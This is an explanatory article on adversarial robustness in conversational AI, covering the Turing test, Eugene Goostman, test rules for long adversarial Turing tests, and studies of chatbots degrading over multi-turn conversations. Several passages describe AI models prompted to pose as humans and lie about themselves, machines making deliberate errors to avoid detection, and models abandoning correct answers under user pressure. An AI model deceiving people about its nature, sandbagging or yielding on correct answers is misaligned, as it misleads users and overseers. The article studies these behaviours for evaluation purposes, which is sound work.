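# Adversarial robustness as a criterion for evaluating conversational AI: what a fair test of a chatbot's weaknesses requires

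## Background: testing a machine by talking to it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. One of the oldest ways to judge such a program is to question it until it gives a bad answer. In an *adversarial test*, the questioner tries in good faith to make the system fail. A system's *adversarial robustness* is how well it performs on the most damaging questions the stated rules allow, rather than on the questions people typically ask. Performance on the two can differ greatly. A program may chat agreeably with people who accept its answers, but contradict itself when someone starts checking them.

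### How a chatbot works

Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of writing. They then train the model further on examples and ratings of answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. To reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

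The text that goes into the model is the *prompt*. It contains what the user typed and often hidden instructions from the company running the service. One message from either side is a *turn*. The model does not change during the conversation. For each reply, the software feeds the exchange so far back into the model, which computes the reply from that text. The *context window* is the most text, counted in tokens, that the model can take in at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to cut or summarise the early turns, and any detail it cuts is lost unless the software stored it elsewhere.

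Developers mostly measure these systems with *static benchmarks*, which give every system the same fixed list of questions and score the answers in the same way. The idea of testing a machine through live conversation is older than any of these benchmarks.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a party game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room, whom Turing called "witnesses", and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people know today, the interrogator holds two typed conversations at once, one with a human and one with a computer, and has to say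 which is the computer. Typing prevents the interrogator from judging by voice or appearance.

In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), sets a small chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about half a minute, the witness answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine built for this game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

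Turing's most telling example is in his reply to the objection that a machine might write a poem without understanding it. He compared the game to a *viva voce*, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the witness's sonnet. The witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. This is *adaptive questioning*, in which each question builds on the previous answer, and a witness who had only memorised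 a commentary on the sonnet would soon be unable to reply.

Turing's proposal leaves much of the test unspecified. The familiar figures of five minutes and 70 per cent come from his forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so an interrogator at that limit would still do much better than chance. The entry on the Turing test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that Turing set neither the length of the game nor the number of games a machine should play. Scholars also disagree about the scoring. Some take the forecast as the pass mark, some require the machine to pass for the human more often than chance, and some compare the interrogator's errors with those in the original man-and-woman game.

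The 1950 paper did not say how skilled the interrogator should be, beyond the word "average" in its forecast. In a 1952 radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury, each of whose members would judge many times, sometimes facing a real man. He added that the jury "should not be expert about machines". Sources disagree about what the jury could ask. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the game rules out the trick questions that computer scientists use to unmask chatbots. But the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, in IEEE Spectrum, that when the other speakers asked Turing what the judge could put to the machine, he answered "Anything". The chess problem and the long addition in the 1950 paper also favour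 the wider reading.

The difficulty of Turing's game depends as much on the human witness as on the judge. A machine has an easier task beside a small child, or an adult who barely writes the language, than beside a fluent and attentive adult. Turing gave no rule for choosing the witness, so organisers have to set the difficulty themselves, and several have done so in ways that favoured the machine.

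### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. The program was very simple. Certain keywords in the user's sentence triggered rules that took the sentence apart, and the program built its reply from the pieces (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). In its best-known form, it played a psychotherapist of the school that mostly repeats the patient's remarks back. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) explains that he chose this role because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party may pose as "knowing almost nothing of the real world". A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that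 the therapist has some purpose in asking, not that the therapist knows nothing about boats.

Contestants for the Loebner Prize found other roles that excused poor replies. Hugh Loebner founded this annual competition in 1990, and from 1991 to 2018 judges tried to tell programs from hidden humans by typed conversation. The last contest, in 2019, dropped the human competitors. Early rules confined each contestant to one topic, and the first winner chose "whimsical conversation", a subject on which nonsense can pass for wit. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, an Australian entrant of the 1990s claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. The time allowed also varied, from five minutes with each contestant in 2003 to more than twenty for a pair in the next few years, then back to five and up to twenty-five. After the first contest, Shieber (1994) argued in *Lessons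 from a Restricted Turing Test* that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, entrants had come nowhere near what Turing had in mind by the end of the century.

The most famous claim that a program had passed the Turing test came from a different event, which Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah organised at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Thirty judges each held five rounds of paired conversations, five minutes to a round, with a human on one side of the screen and one of five programs on the other. The most successful program was Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. Communications of the ACM noted that its developers had put more effort than their rivals into a personality and a life history. Press reports gave its score as 33 per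 cent, and Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* gave the usual description, that the program had convinced 10 of the 30 judges it was a real person.

Judges could mark each party as human, machine or unsure, and Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, counted both "human" and "unsure" verdicts as successes for the program Goostman. Their notes on the ten successes record six verdicts of "human" and four of "unsure". Only a fifth of the judges therefore took the program for a person, and it passes the 30 per cent threshold that the organisers drew from Turing's forecast only if the unsure judges are included.

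Warwick and Shah also printed the ten conversations, which are more instructive than the score. The judges sent Goostman between four and nine messages each, many of them about the weather. When a question was awkward, the program changed the subject. When asked its weight, it cited a grandfather's advice against volunteering information. In all ten conversations it asked where the judge came from or lived, using one of three nearly fixed wordings, and in four of them the wording was "And I forgot to ask you where you are from". This repetition is obvious when the transcripts are compared, but a judge who had a single five-minute conversation with the program could not notice it. One of the judges it fooled was an expert on robotics, so knowledge of machines did not guarantee that a judge would identify the program under these rules.

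The persona helped Goostman by making its poor answers weaker evidence that it was a machine. A poor answer is evidence of a machine only to the extent that a machine is more likely to give it than the sort of human the witness appears to be. Suppose that nine in ten programs would fumble a certain question, but only one in twenty educated adults would. A fumbled answer is then eighteen times as likely to come from a program as from such an adult. If half of all 13-year-olds writing in a foreign language would fumble it too, the ratio drops to less than two, and the judge learns very little. Only one of the ten judges heard that Goostman was 13, but four of the six who took it for human thought it was a non-native speaker of English, so the odd phrasing helped even without the biography.

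None of this was cheating under Turing's rules. In the 1952 discussion Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", and Proudfoot counts posing as a foreigner among them, though she denies that Goostman passed. The interrogator can respond by choosing questions for which the persona would not excuse a bad answer. Later that month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a conversation in which he asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. The program said it would have to think about it. When asked how many legs a camel has, it said "something between 2 and 4", and it gave the same range for an ant. A 13-year-old could answer these questions correctly, whatever his first language. Aaronson was an *informed judge*, someone who knows how such programs work and where they tend to break, and he needed only a few plain questions to expose this one.

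### Fixed questions and live ones

Static benchmarks avoid many of these problems. Every system gets the same questions, charm doesn't affect the scores, and another laboratory can repeat the test cheaply. The General Language Understanding Evaluation, for example, tests language models on a standard set of tasks so that researchers can rank them. Few methods are better for tracking progress from one model to the next.

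A system may have already seen a fixed test question. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where benchmark questions end up, often with their answers. A high score may therefore reflect skill, memory, or a mix of both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Keeping the questions secret helps for a while, but people who tune successive versions of a model against the same hidden list still fit it to that list.

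In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block considered an extreme form of this worry, a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up a stored reply to everything the interrogator could say. A benchmark of ten thousand questions needs only ten thousand stored answers. But if an interrogator has just a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, ten turns allow 10³⁰ different lines of questioning, too many to store a reply for each. Turing and the mathematician Max Newman made much the same point in the 1952 broadcast, saying that a search of this kind might take "thousands of millions of years". Live questioning therefore makes memorised answers less useful. They still have some value, because a language model is not a lookup table and a favourite trick question becomes useless once enough people have posted it online.

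A fixed list of questions also can't be adapted to the system's answers. When an answer is correct, the benchmark records a point and goes to the next question, whereas Turing's examiner would have asked a follow-up, such as the one about winter. A follow-up can reveal that the system had a nonsensical reason for its correct answer, or that it will abandon the answer as soon as the examiner expresses doubt. Researchers have therefore returned to conversation as a test, even though language models have now won five-minute imitation games like the one that made Goostman famous.

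In live questioning, no two systems face quite the same test, and the result depends on who is asking. Failures are also easy to collect. Turing knew from mathematical logic that for any given machine there are questions it must answer wrongly or not at all. He gave this little weight because people often answer wrongly too, and catching one machine out is a "petty triumph" over that machine alone. Moreover, a machine that does badly in the imitation game may still be able to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates whether a computer can pass from what a pass would tell us. Similarly, whether a skilled questioner can make a chatbot fail is separate from what the failure shows. It might reveal a fault that ordinary users will soon run into, or one that only an expert with time to spare would find. It might also be a mistake that most people would make, or a chance error that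 would not recur if the interrogator asked again.

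## What adversarial robustness means in a conversation

Two chatbots can score the same on ordinary questions and have very different weaknesses. Suppose 2 per cent of the questions people ask involve counting the letters in a word. The first chatbot fails all of these and answers everything else correctly, while the second fails a random 2 per cent of questions of every kind. Both would score 98 per cent in a survey of ordinary use. An interrogator who knows the first chatbot's weakness can make it fail with one question, but has no question that reliably makes the second fail.

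The 98 per cent is each chatbot's *average-case performance*, its expected score over typical questions. If P(q) is how often question q comes up among typical questions, and s(q) is the system's average score on it, from 0 to 1, then

average-case performance = Σ P(q) × s(q), summed over all questions q.

*Worst-case performance* is the lowest score an interrogator can force with the moves the rules allow and a given *question budget*, meaning the number of questions, conversations, hours and attempts. In a conversation the interrogator chooses a whole strategy π, a rule for picking each question in the light of the answers so far. Write Π(M, B) for all the strategies that use only the allowed moves M and stay within the budget B, and S(π) for the score of the conversation that results. Then

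worst-case performance = the minimum of E[S(π)] over all strategies π in Π(M, B).

E is the expected value over the randomness in the system's replies. In a strict test, S might be 1 if the system completes the whole conversation without a failure, and 0 otherwise. With a budget of one question, the worst-case score is then 0 for the first chatbot and 0.98 for the second.

Allowing more moves or questions can lower this minimum but never raise it, so a worst-case score means little unless M and B are stated. Nobody can try every strategy, so real interrogators ask the most damaging questions they can think of, and a cleverer interrogator might do more damage. The score from an actual test is therefore an upper limit on worst-case performance, since the system can do at least this badly.

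### Which moves the rules allow

Much of the research on adversarial robustness grew out of image recognition. A program labels a picture, and the adversary alters the pixels to make it choose the wrong label. In a well-known demonstration from 2014, a program that had recognised a panda labelled it a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to see. Researchers usually allow each pixel to change by only a small amount. This limit defines which changes the adversary may make, and it keeps the correct label the same, because such small changes don't alter what the picture shows.

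A conversation has no natural cap of this kind, because the interrogator writes the text from scratch and there is no original to stay close to. Small changes can also change the right answer. "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which of these mushrooms are unsafe to eat?" differ by two letters and need opposite answers, while a complete rewording of the first question may leave its answer unchanged. The right reply can also depend on earlier turns, half of which the interrogator wrote.

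A fair test therefore needs written rules on whether the interrogator may lie, switch languages halfway through, paste in a forty-page document, type nonsense, claim to be the system's developer, or abandon a conversation that is going nowhere and start another. The rules depend on what the test is for. A bank's chatbot ought to cope with customers who lie or mistype, but few customers will send it strings of random symbols. Some recent tests state at least some of their limits. *RogueAI* (2026), for example, presents a detective game in which one judge interrogates two AI agents to detect deception, with a limit on the number of turns.

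### What the adversary is trying to show

An interrogator may want to show that the witness is a machine, that it contradicts itself, or that it gives wrong answers. A system can fail any one of these tests and do well on the others. For example, an ordinary chatbot asked what it had for breakfast will probably reply that it is an AI and doesn't eat. That answer reveals that it is a machine, but it is also true and consistent with its earlier answers.

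The same model might instead get a *persona prompt*, which tells it to speak as a particular kind of person, such as a retired bus driver from Leeds. It might then say that it had toast, that it has one sister, and that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Plenty of people believe this about Sydney, so the mistake is hardly evidence of a machine. The model is also consistent if it names Sydney every time, but it contradicts itself if it mentions forty turns later that it grew up as an only child. The interrogator couldn't catch that contradiction with a reference book, because the sister never existed.

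*Internal consistency* means that a system's statements don't contradict each other, and *external consistency* means that its factual claims are true. If two factual claims contradict each other, at least one must be false, even when the interrogator can't tell which. But a system can be internally consistent and still be wrong, for example by repeating the same false claim.

Real failures can be harder to classify. *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2014) includes a conversation between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Eugene Goostman, a program that made the news that year. Kurzweil asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if it held two and he added two more, and Goostman answered that it had forgotten the exact number. This answer contradicts nothing and makes no false claim about marbles, but very few 13-year-olds would give it. Kurzweil also told the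 program that he lived in the capital of the United States. It named the city as Washington, then complained twice more that he still hadn't told it where he lived. These complaints contradicted the record of the conversation, but not any claim the program had made about the world.

Doing better on one target can even mean doing worse on another. Turing's imagined machine got its addition wrong on purpose, to avoid looking like a machine. Current language models benefit from the same effect. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones explains that with the right prompts the models can show the "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" of people. Fallibility helps a chatbot in an imitation game but is a defect when it gives medical advice. A clinic doesn't need patients to mistake its chatbot for a person, so it learns almost nothing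 from hearing that a chatbot failed a Turing test.

### What a single failure is worth

Whatever the target, an interrogator with enough questions will usually find some failure. If a witness fails each question with probability p, and the failures are independent of each other, its chance of getting through n questions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

P(at least one failure in n questions) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

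A system that fails on 2 per cent of questions has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of failing at least once in fifty questions. The same interrogation would also catch a rather careful person, who fails on only 1 per cent of questions, about 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

A report that an interrogator "found a failure" is thus weak evidence. It is only about 1.6 times as likely for this machine as for this person, even though the machine fails twice as often per question. Asking more questions makes such a report even less informative, because after 200 of them the chance of finding a failure is 98 per cent for the machine and 87 per cent for the person. Repeated attempts have the same effect. If twenty people each put fifty questions to a chatbot and only the one with the most embarrassing transcript publishes it, the published failure is the result of a thousand questions.

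Knowing how many times a machine failed is more useful than knowing only that it failed. Exactly one failure in fifty questions is only 1.2 times as likely from the machine as from the person, but exactly three failures are about five times as likely. A report should therefore give the number of questions and failures, both for the machine and for people who took the same test.

A test that finds no failures also needs careful interpretation. A system that fails one question in twenty on average still has an 8 per cent chance of answering fifty in a row without a failure. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, takes about 300 answers without a failure.

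All these figures assume that failures are independent, but in real conversations they often aren't. A language model's earlier mistakes remain in its input and may lead to more, so failures can cluster. At the same average failure rate, clustering means that more conversations have no failures while others have several. The figures also assume that the interrogator picks questions blindly. If skill raises the chance of a failure from 2 to 10 per cent per question, ten questions have a 65 per cent chance of causing at least one failure, slightly higher than fifty blind ones. Judging a question budget therefore requires knowing the interrogator's skill as well as the number of questions.

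### The long, informed, adversarial Turing test

The forecasting website Metaculus has published one of the more careful sets of rules for unmasking a machine. Its purpose was to let people predict when a machine would pass. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) gives each adjective in its title a definition:

- *Long*: the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours.
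- *Informed*: all the judges, and all the human confederates (the hidden people who compete with the machine), have an expert understanding of current AI systems and of the ways they fail.
- *Adversarial*: the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, and the confederates try in good faith to show that they are human.

The AI has instructions to pretend to be human. It passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the confederates.

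Without the time condition, a judge could ask too few questions. Goostman's judges sent between four and nine messages in five minutes, and at that pace two hours would allow roughly 100 to 200. A witness that slips on 2 per cent of questions has a 17 per cent chance of slipping at least once in nine messages and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. The two hours must also be consecutive, so that a judge can return to something the witness claimed an hour before. Twenty-four separate five-minute chats wouldn't allow that. But the definition only requires the AI to talk with "judges" for two hours, and doesn't give all of that time to any one judge. Read literally, it would allow 24 judges to take turns of five minutes each.

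The judges should be experts because uninformed ones might waste the two hours on trick questions that stopped working years ago. The confederates should be experts too, because a judge looking for machine-like habits may find them in a stiff or long-winded human, and every such mistake helps the AI. A confederate who knows how language models usually write can avoid sounding like one and can offer the judge something that would be hard for a model to fake.

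It also matters that both the judge and the human confederate act in good faith. A judge who only makes small talk measures something close to average-case performance, and a confederate who pretends to be a robot for fun is easy for the AI to beat.

The pass mark is lenient by comparison. With five confederates, 20 per cent is one person, so a judge counts in the AI's favour if they rate it above just one human. Suppose that 45 judges out of 100 correctly put the AI last of the six. Guesswork would put it there only 17 times in 100, so the judges can clearly detect some difference, yet the AI passes because the other 55 rated it above at least one human. A pass would show that half the judges found the AI more convincing than the weakest of several experts, which is less than most people would mean by "indistinguishable from a human".

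### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They disagreed about where a machine's weakest point lies. Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, argued that most of what people know about having a body and feelings has never been written down, so a computer that learns from books would lack that knowledge and could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Kurzweil replied that a competent judge can test every part of human thought through written language, so a machine without human-level intelligence could not get through the questioning with tricks.

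*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules they agreed. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three human "foils", by text message. Every interview lasts two hours, which closes the gap in the Metaculus definition. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. Each judge then gives a verdict of human or machine on every candidate and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

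- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
- Its median rank must be equal to or higher than the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

Both conditions are needed because a machine can meet either one and fail the other. If three generous judges call all four candidates human but rank the computer last each time, the computer meets the first condition. It fails the second because its median rank is 1 and no foil has a median below 2. If all three judges instead recognise the computer as a machine, but also mistake two dull foils for machines and rank both below it, the computer meets the second condition without having fooled anybody.

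The ranking condition is also much harder to meet than the Metaculus pass mark. If the judges could not tell the computer from the foils, its rank would depend on chance, with four candidates competing for the top two places. Ties go in the computer's favour, so it would succeed more often than not, but a perfect imitation could still fail. The number of trials therefore matters, and the general rules require at least three but don't state how many the computer must pass. A machine with an even chance in each of three independent trials would have an 88 per cent chance of passing at least one and a 13 per cent chance of passing all three. A committee of three has to settle such details. Each bettor fills one seat, and the third goes to someone they both accept. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, picks a middle-ground member.

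Several smaller conditions keep irrelevant factors from deciding the test. The foils must be strangers to the judges, since a judge could otherwise identify a friend by mentioning a shared holiday. All candidates may invent their life histories, because a computer that had to tell the truth would give itself away when asked about its childhood. Kurzweil thought the computer still had the harder task, since it must invent a coherent life while a foil can remember a real one. False statements about oneself therefore don't count as faults, though inconsistent ones may reveal the computer. The 2002 rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, including an external computer. Today, this definition prevents foils from having a chatbot write their replies and judges from running the transcripts through detection software.

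The wager's rules, unlike those of Metaculus, don't require judges to know anything about AI. Both men wrote about a smart or competent judge, but their rules leave the choice of judges to the committee, which could appoint three experts or three people who have never thought about how a chatbot fails.

When Goostman's organisers announced their result, people wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning, but he did not accept that he had won. He thought five minutes was too short and that the persona of a foreign child restricted the conversation. Long Now's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be?* also contrasted the five minutes with the wager's two hours.

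### Forecasts and the tests held so far

In October 2025, the central estimate of the 175 forecasters on the Metaculus question was that an AI would first pass the long, informed, adversarial test on 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked Metaculus users about the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, and in October 2025 its 525 forecasters gave the machine an 85 per cent chance of passing before 2030. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were less confident. In November 2025, a list of related markets on the Manifold page *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed a 52 per cent chance.

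Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the gap between the two Metaculus figures. A central estimate of May 2029 puts not much more than half of the probability before 2030, yet the wager, which has a stricter pass mark, gets 85 per cent. Part of the explanation may be that the wager's rules provide for a final session in 2029, whereas an AI can pass the other test only if somebody organises it and publishes the result. The forecasts therefore depend partly on whether people are expected to hold the tests.

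Later forecasts concern broader questions. In June 2026 Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in February 2033, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. According to Longterm Wiki, the criteria include a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio but also require general robotic abilities, so the date does not directly forecast when an AI will pass the conversational test. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on any high-quality adversarial Turing test, showed an expected year of 2046 in May 2026. The market's last answer, at about 2050, also covers all later years, so an average of 2046 puts most of the probability in the 2040s or beyond. Traders had previously expected a much earlier date. When the page showed 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62 per cent.

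No test under either set of rules appears to have taken place, and the passes researchers have reported come from easier conditions. In the University of California San Diego's experiments, models passed for human as often as real people did, in conversations that lasted 5 or 15 minutes, according to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses transcripts from the five-minute version, describes 284 participants whom the experimenters randomly assigned to question or answer. Neither the interrogators nor the human witnesses had to be experts.

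A Finnish test reached a similar result in September 2026. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) started from the expectation that Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder, but in 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is small enough that judges with a true accuracy of 60% would produce a right-wrong split at least this poor about one time in five.

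Some Manifold traders doubt that a proper entrant will ever exist, because developers train their models to be honest and the winner would have to lie about itself for hours. The San Diego experiments weaken this objection, since prompts were enough to make existing models pose as people, though the models had to do so for at most 15 minutes.

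## What long questioning reveals

*Sustained questioning*, which continues over many turns of one conversation or over several conversations, can produce more failures than a short test in three different ways:

- *More chances to fail*: the risk on each question stays the same, and the interrogator simply asks more of them.
- *Accumulated error*: an early mistake causes later ones.
- *Accumulated pressure*: the user keeps objecting, and the model becomes more likely to give up an answer that was right.

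If long conversations reveal more failures only because they give the interrogator more chances to find them, enough short ones would reveal just as many. But if errors or pressure accumulate during a conversation, a test needs long conversations too, because some failures won't appear in short ones, however many the interrogator holds.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often leave details out of their first message and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects a model's answers. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page.

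The researchers took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, captions for tables and summaries of documents, and solving school arithmetic problems. They split each instruction into *shards*, short messages that each add one piece of information, and checked every split by hand.

The first version of the paper by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gives the example of Jay, a boy preparing for a snowball fight. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. When the question is split across several messages, the user first asks how long Jay needs and mentions the melting last. A model that answers before then will probably say three hours. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, and the model has to discard its earlier answer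 to get this right.

GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fit the conversation so far. The model under test got no warning that the request was incomplete. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out.

Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The forms were the original text, all the shards listed in one message, and the shards spread over several turns. Scores on the list were 95 per cent of those on the original text, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. When the shards came one at a time, every model did worse on every task, and scores fell by an average of 39 per cent.

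Both versions of the paper also mention a fall from 90 to 65 per cent, which looks like a different result from the 39 per cent loss. The 39 per cent is a relative loss. The researchers divided each model's score on the split instructions by its score on the originals for each task, and the ratios averaged 0.61. A fall from 90 to 65 is 25 percentage points, or a relative loss of 28 per cent. Those two scores can't be averages over all six tasks, because the best scores were only about 57 per cent for captions and 31 per cent for summaries. They roughly fit the stronger models on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, where GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94 to 63.

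### Ability and dependability

A lower average could mean that the models had lost the ability to do the tasks, or that they did them less dependably. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction, using two measures:

aptitude = the 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Roughly speaking, aptitude is the score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one.

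Suppose a model gets ten instructions in full, always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth. Its average is 90, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 0. When the instructions arrive in pieces, its average drops to 60. If the model always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its aptitude has fallen to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. But if it solves each of the same nine in six or seven runs out of ten, it can still do the tasks but users can't rely on it, so its aptitude stays at 90 and its unreliability rises to 90.

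The actual results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 in good runs and from 68 to 24 in bad ones. The *temperature* setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Lowering it to zero still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs.

More chances to fail can't explain this loss. Each conversation concerned a single task, and the model got credit for its best answer, so extra turns gave it more chances to succeed. The conversations also didn't exceed the context window, since most were under 8,000 tokens.

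Splitting an instruction across messages mattered more than the number of messages. In a further experiment, the researchers cut 31 of the more complex instructions into two to eight shards. GPT-4o's bad runs scored 81 on the whole instruction, 38 when it came in two messages and 19 when it came in eight, so most of the drop came with the first split. Performance did not fall on a translation task, in which the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time and the model could translate each pair and add it to the rest without revising anything. The researchers tried this on only two models, but it suggests that extra turns do little harm unless a later message changes what the earlier answer should have been.

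The simulated user in all these conversations withholds some information at first, but it doesn't lie or argue against correct answers, and it supplies everything the model needs by the end. The 39 per cent is therefore far from a worst-case figure. Laban and colleagues expect larger losses even with ordinary users, because people misunderstand things and give up. But they concede that revealing one small fact per turn is unrealistic. Their tasks were also all in English and had answers that a program could score, so the result may not carry over to creative writing.

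### Newer models and their own earlier replies

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on newer models. The loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 39 per cent is relative to the original text, whereas The Decoder describes a comparison between split messages and a single prompt containing all the shards. Measured against the single prompt, the loss in the first study would have been about 36 per cent.

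A later paper, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026), found the same pattern in five models on the same six kinds of task. Splitting the instructions lowered all five models' scores, by between 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 22.4 points for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, so the much newer Luna still lost about 70 per cent as much. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the loss persisted even when models could retrieve documents.

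Accumulated error is a plausible cause of the lower scores. Llama 3.1-8B, the smallest model in the original study, averaged 16 when it first offered an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 40 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues also tried adding a final message in which they listed every shard again and told the model its earlier answers were wrong. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, still 14 points below the 91 it scored when it got the same list with no conversation before it.

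Li and colleagues tested the effect of the model's own words more directly. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, a small part of the loss, but there were large effects in both directions. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the change fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones to fail. Scores rose by 22 points for commands to other software and fell by 13 for code, perhaps because an early draft of a program helps the model write the final one.

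The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were probably luck, since each conversation had about six replies to try and the model's output varied between runs. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

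Much of the remaining loss may come from having to piece together a request from scattered messages. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models can do the task but misread what the user wants. It proposes a separate program that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction, which reduced the loss considerably. Research reviewed in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) suggests that models also struggle to correct their mistakes unaided, but can often fix an error once someone points out where it is.

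### Pushing back against a correct answer

A test of accumulated pressure requires the user to object to the model's answers. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent up to eight follow-up messages meant to talk it out of the answer. The data included 36,951 turns.

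The researchers recorded when each model first gave way and applied *survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. It relies on two quantities. The *hazard* h(t) is the share of conversations that fail in round t, out of those that had not failed before. *Survival* S(t) is the share that have still not failed after round t:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

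Here is an invented example with 100 conversations:

| Round | Still correct at the start | Fail in this round | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

The same number of conversations fail in round 3 as in round 2, but the hazard rises because fewer conversations are left. A conversation that gets through all eight rounds is *censored*, which means the researchers know only that it had not failed by then.

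If long questioning only gave the model more chances to fail, the hazard would stay roughly constant. A rising hazard suggests that something accumulates over the conversation. It can't be wrong answers, because the hazard at each point is calculated only from conversations that have had none so far.

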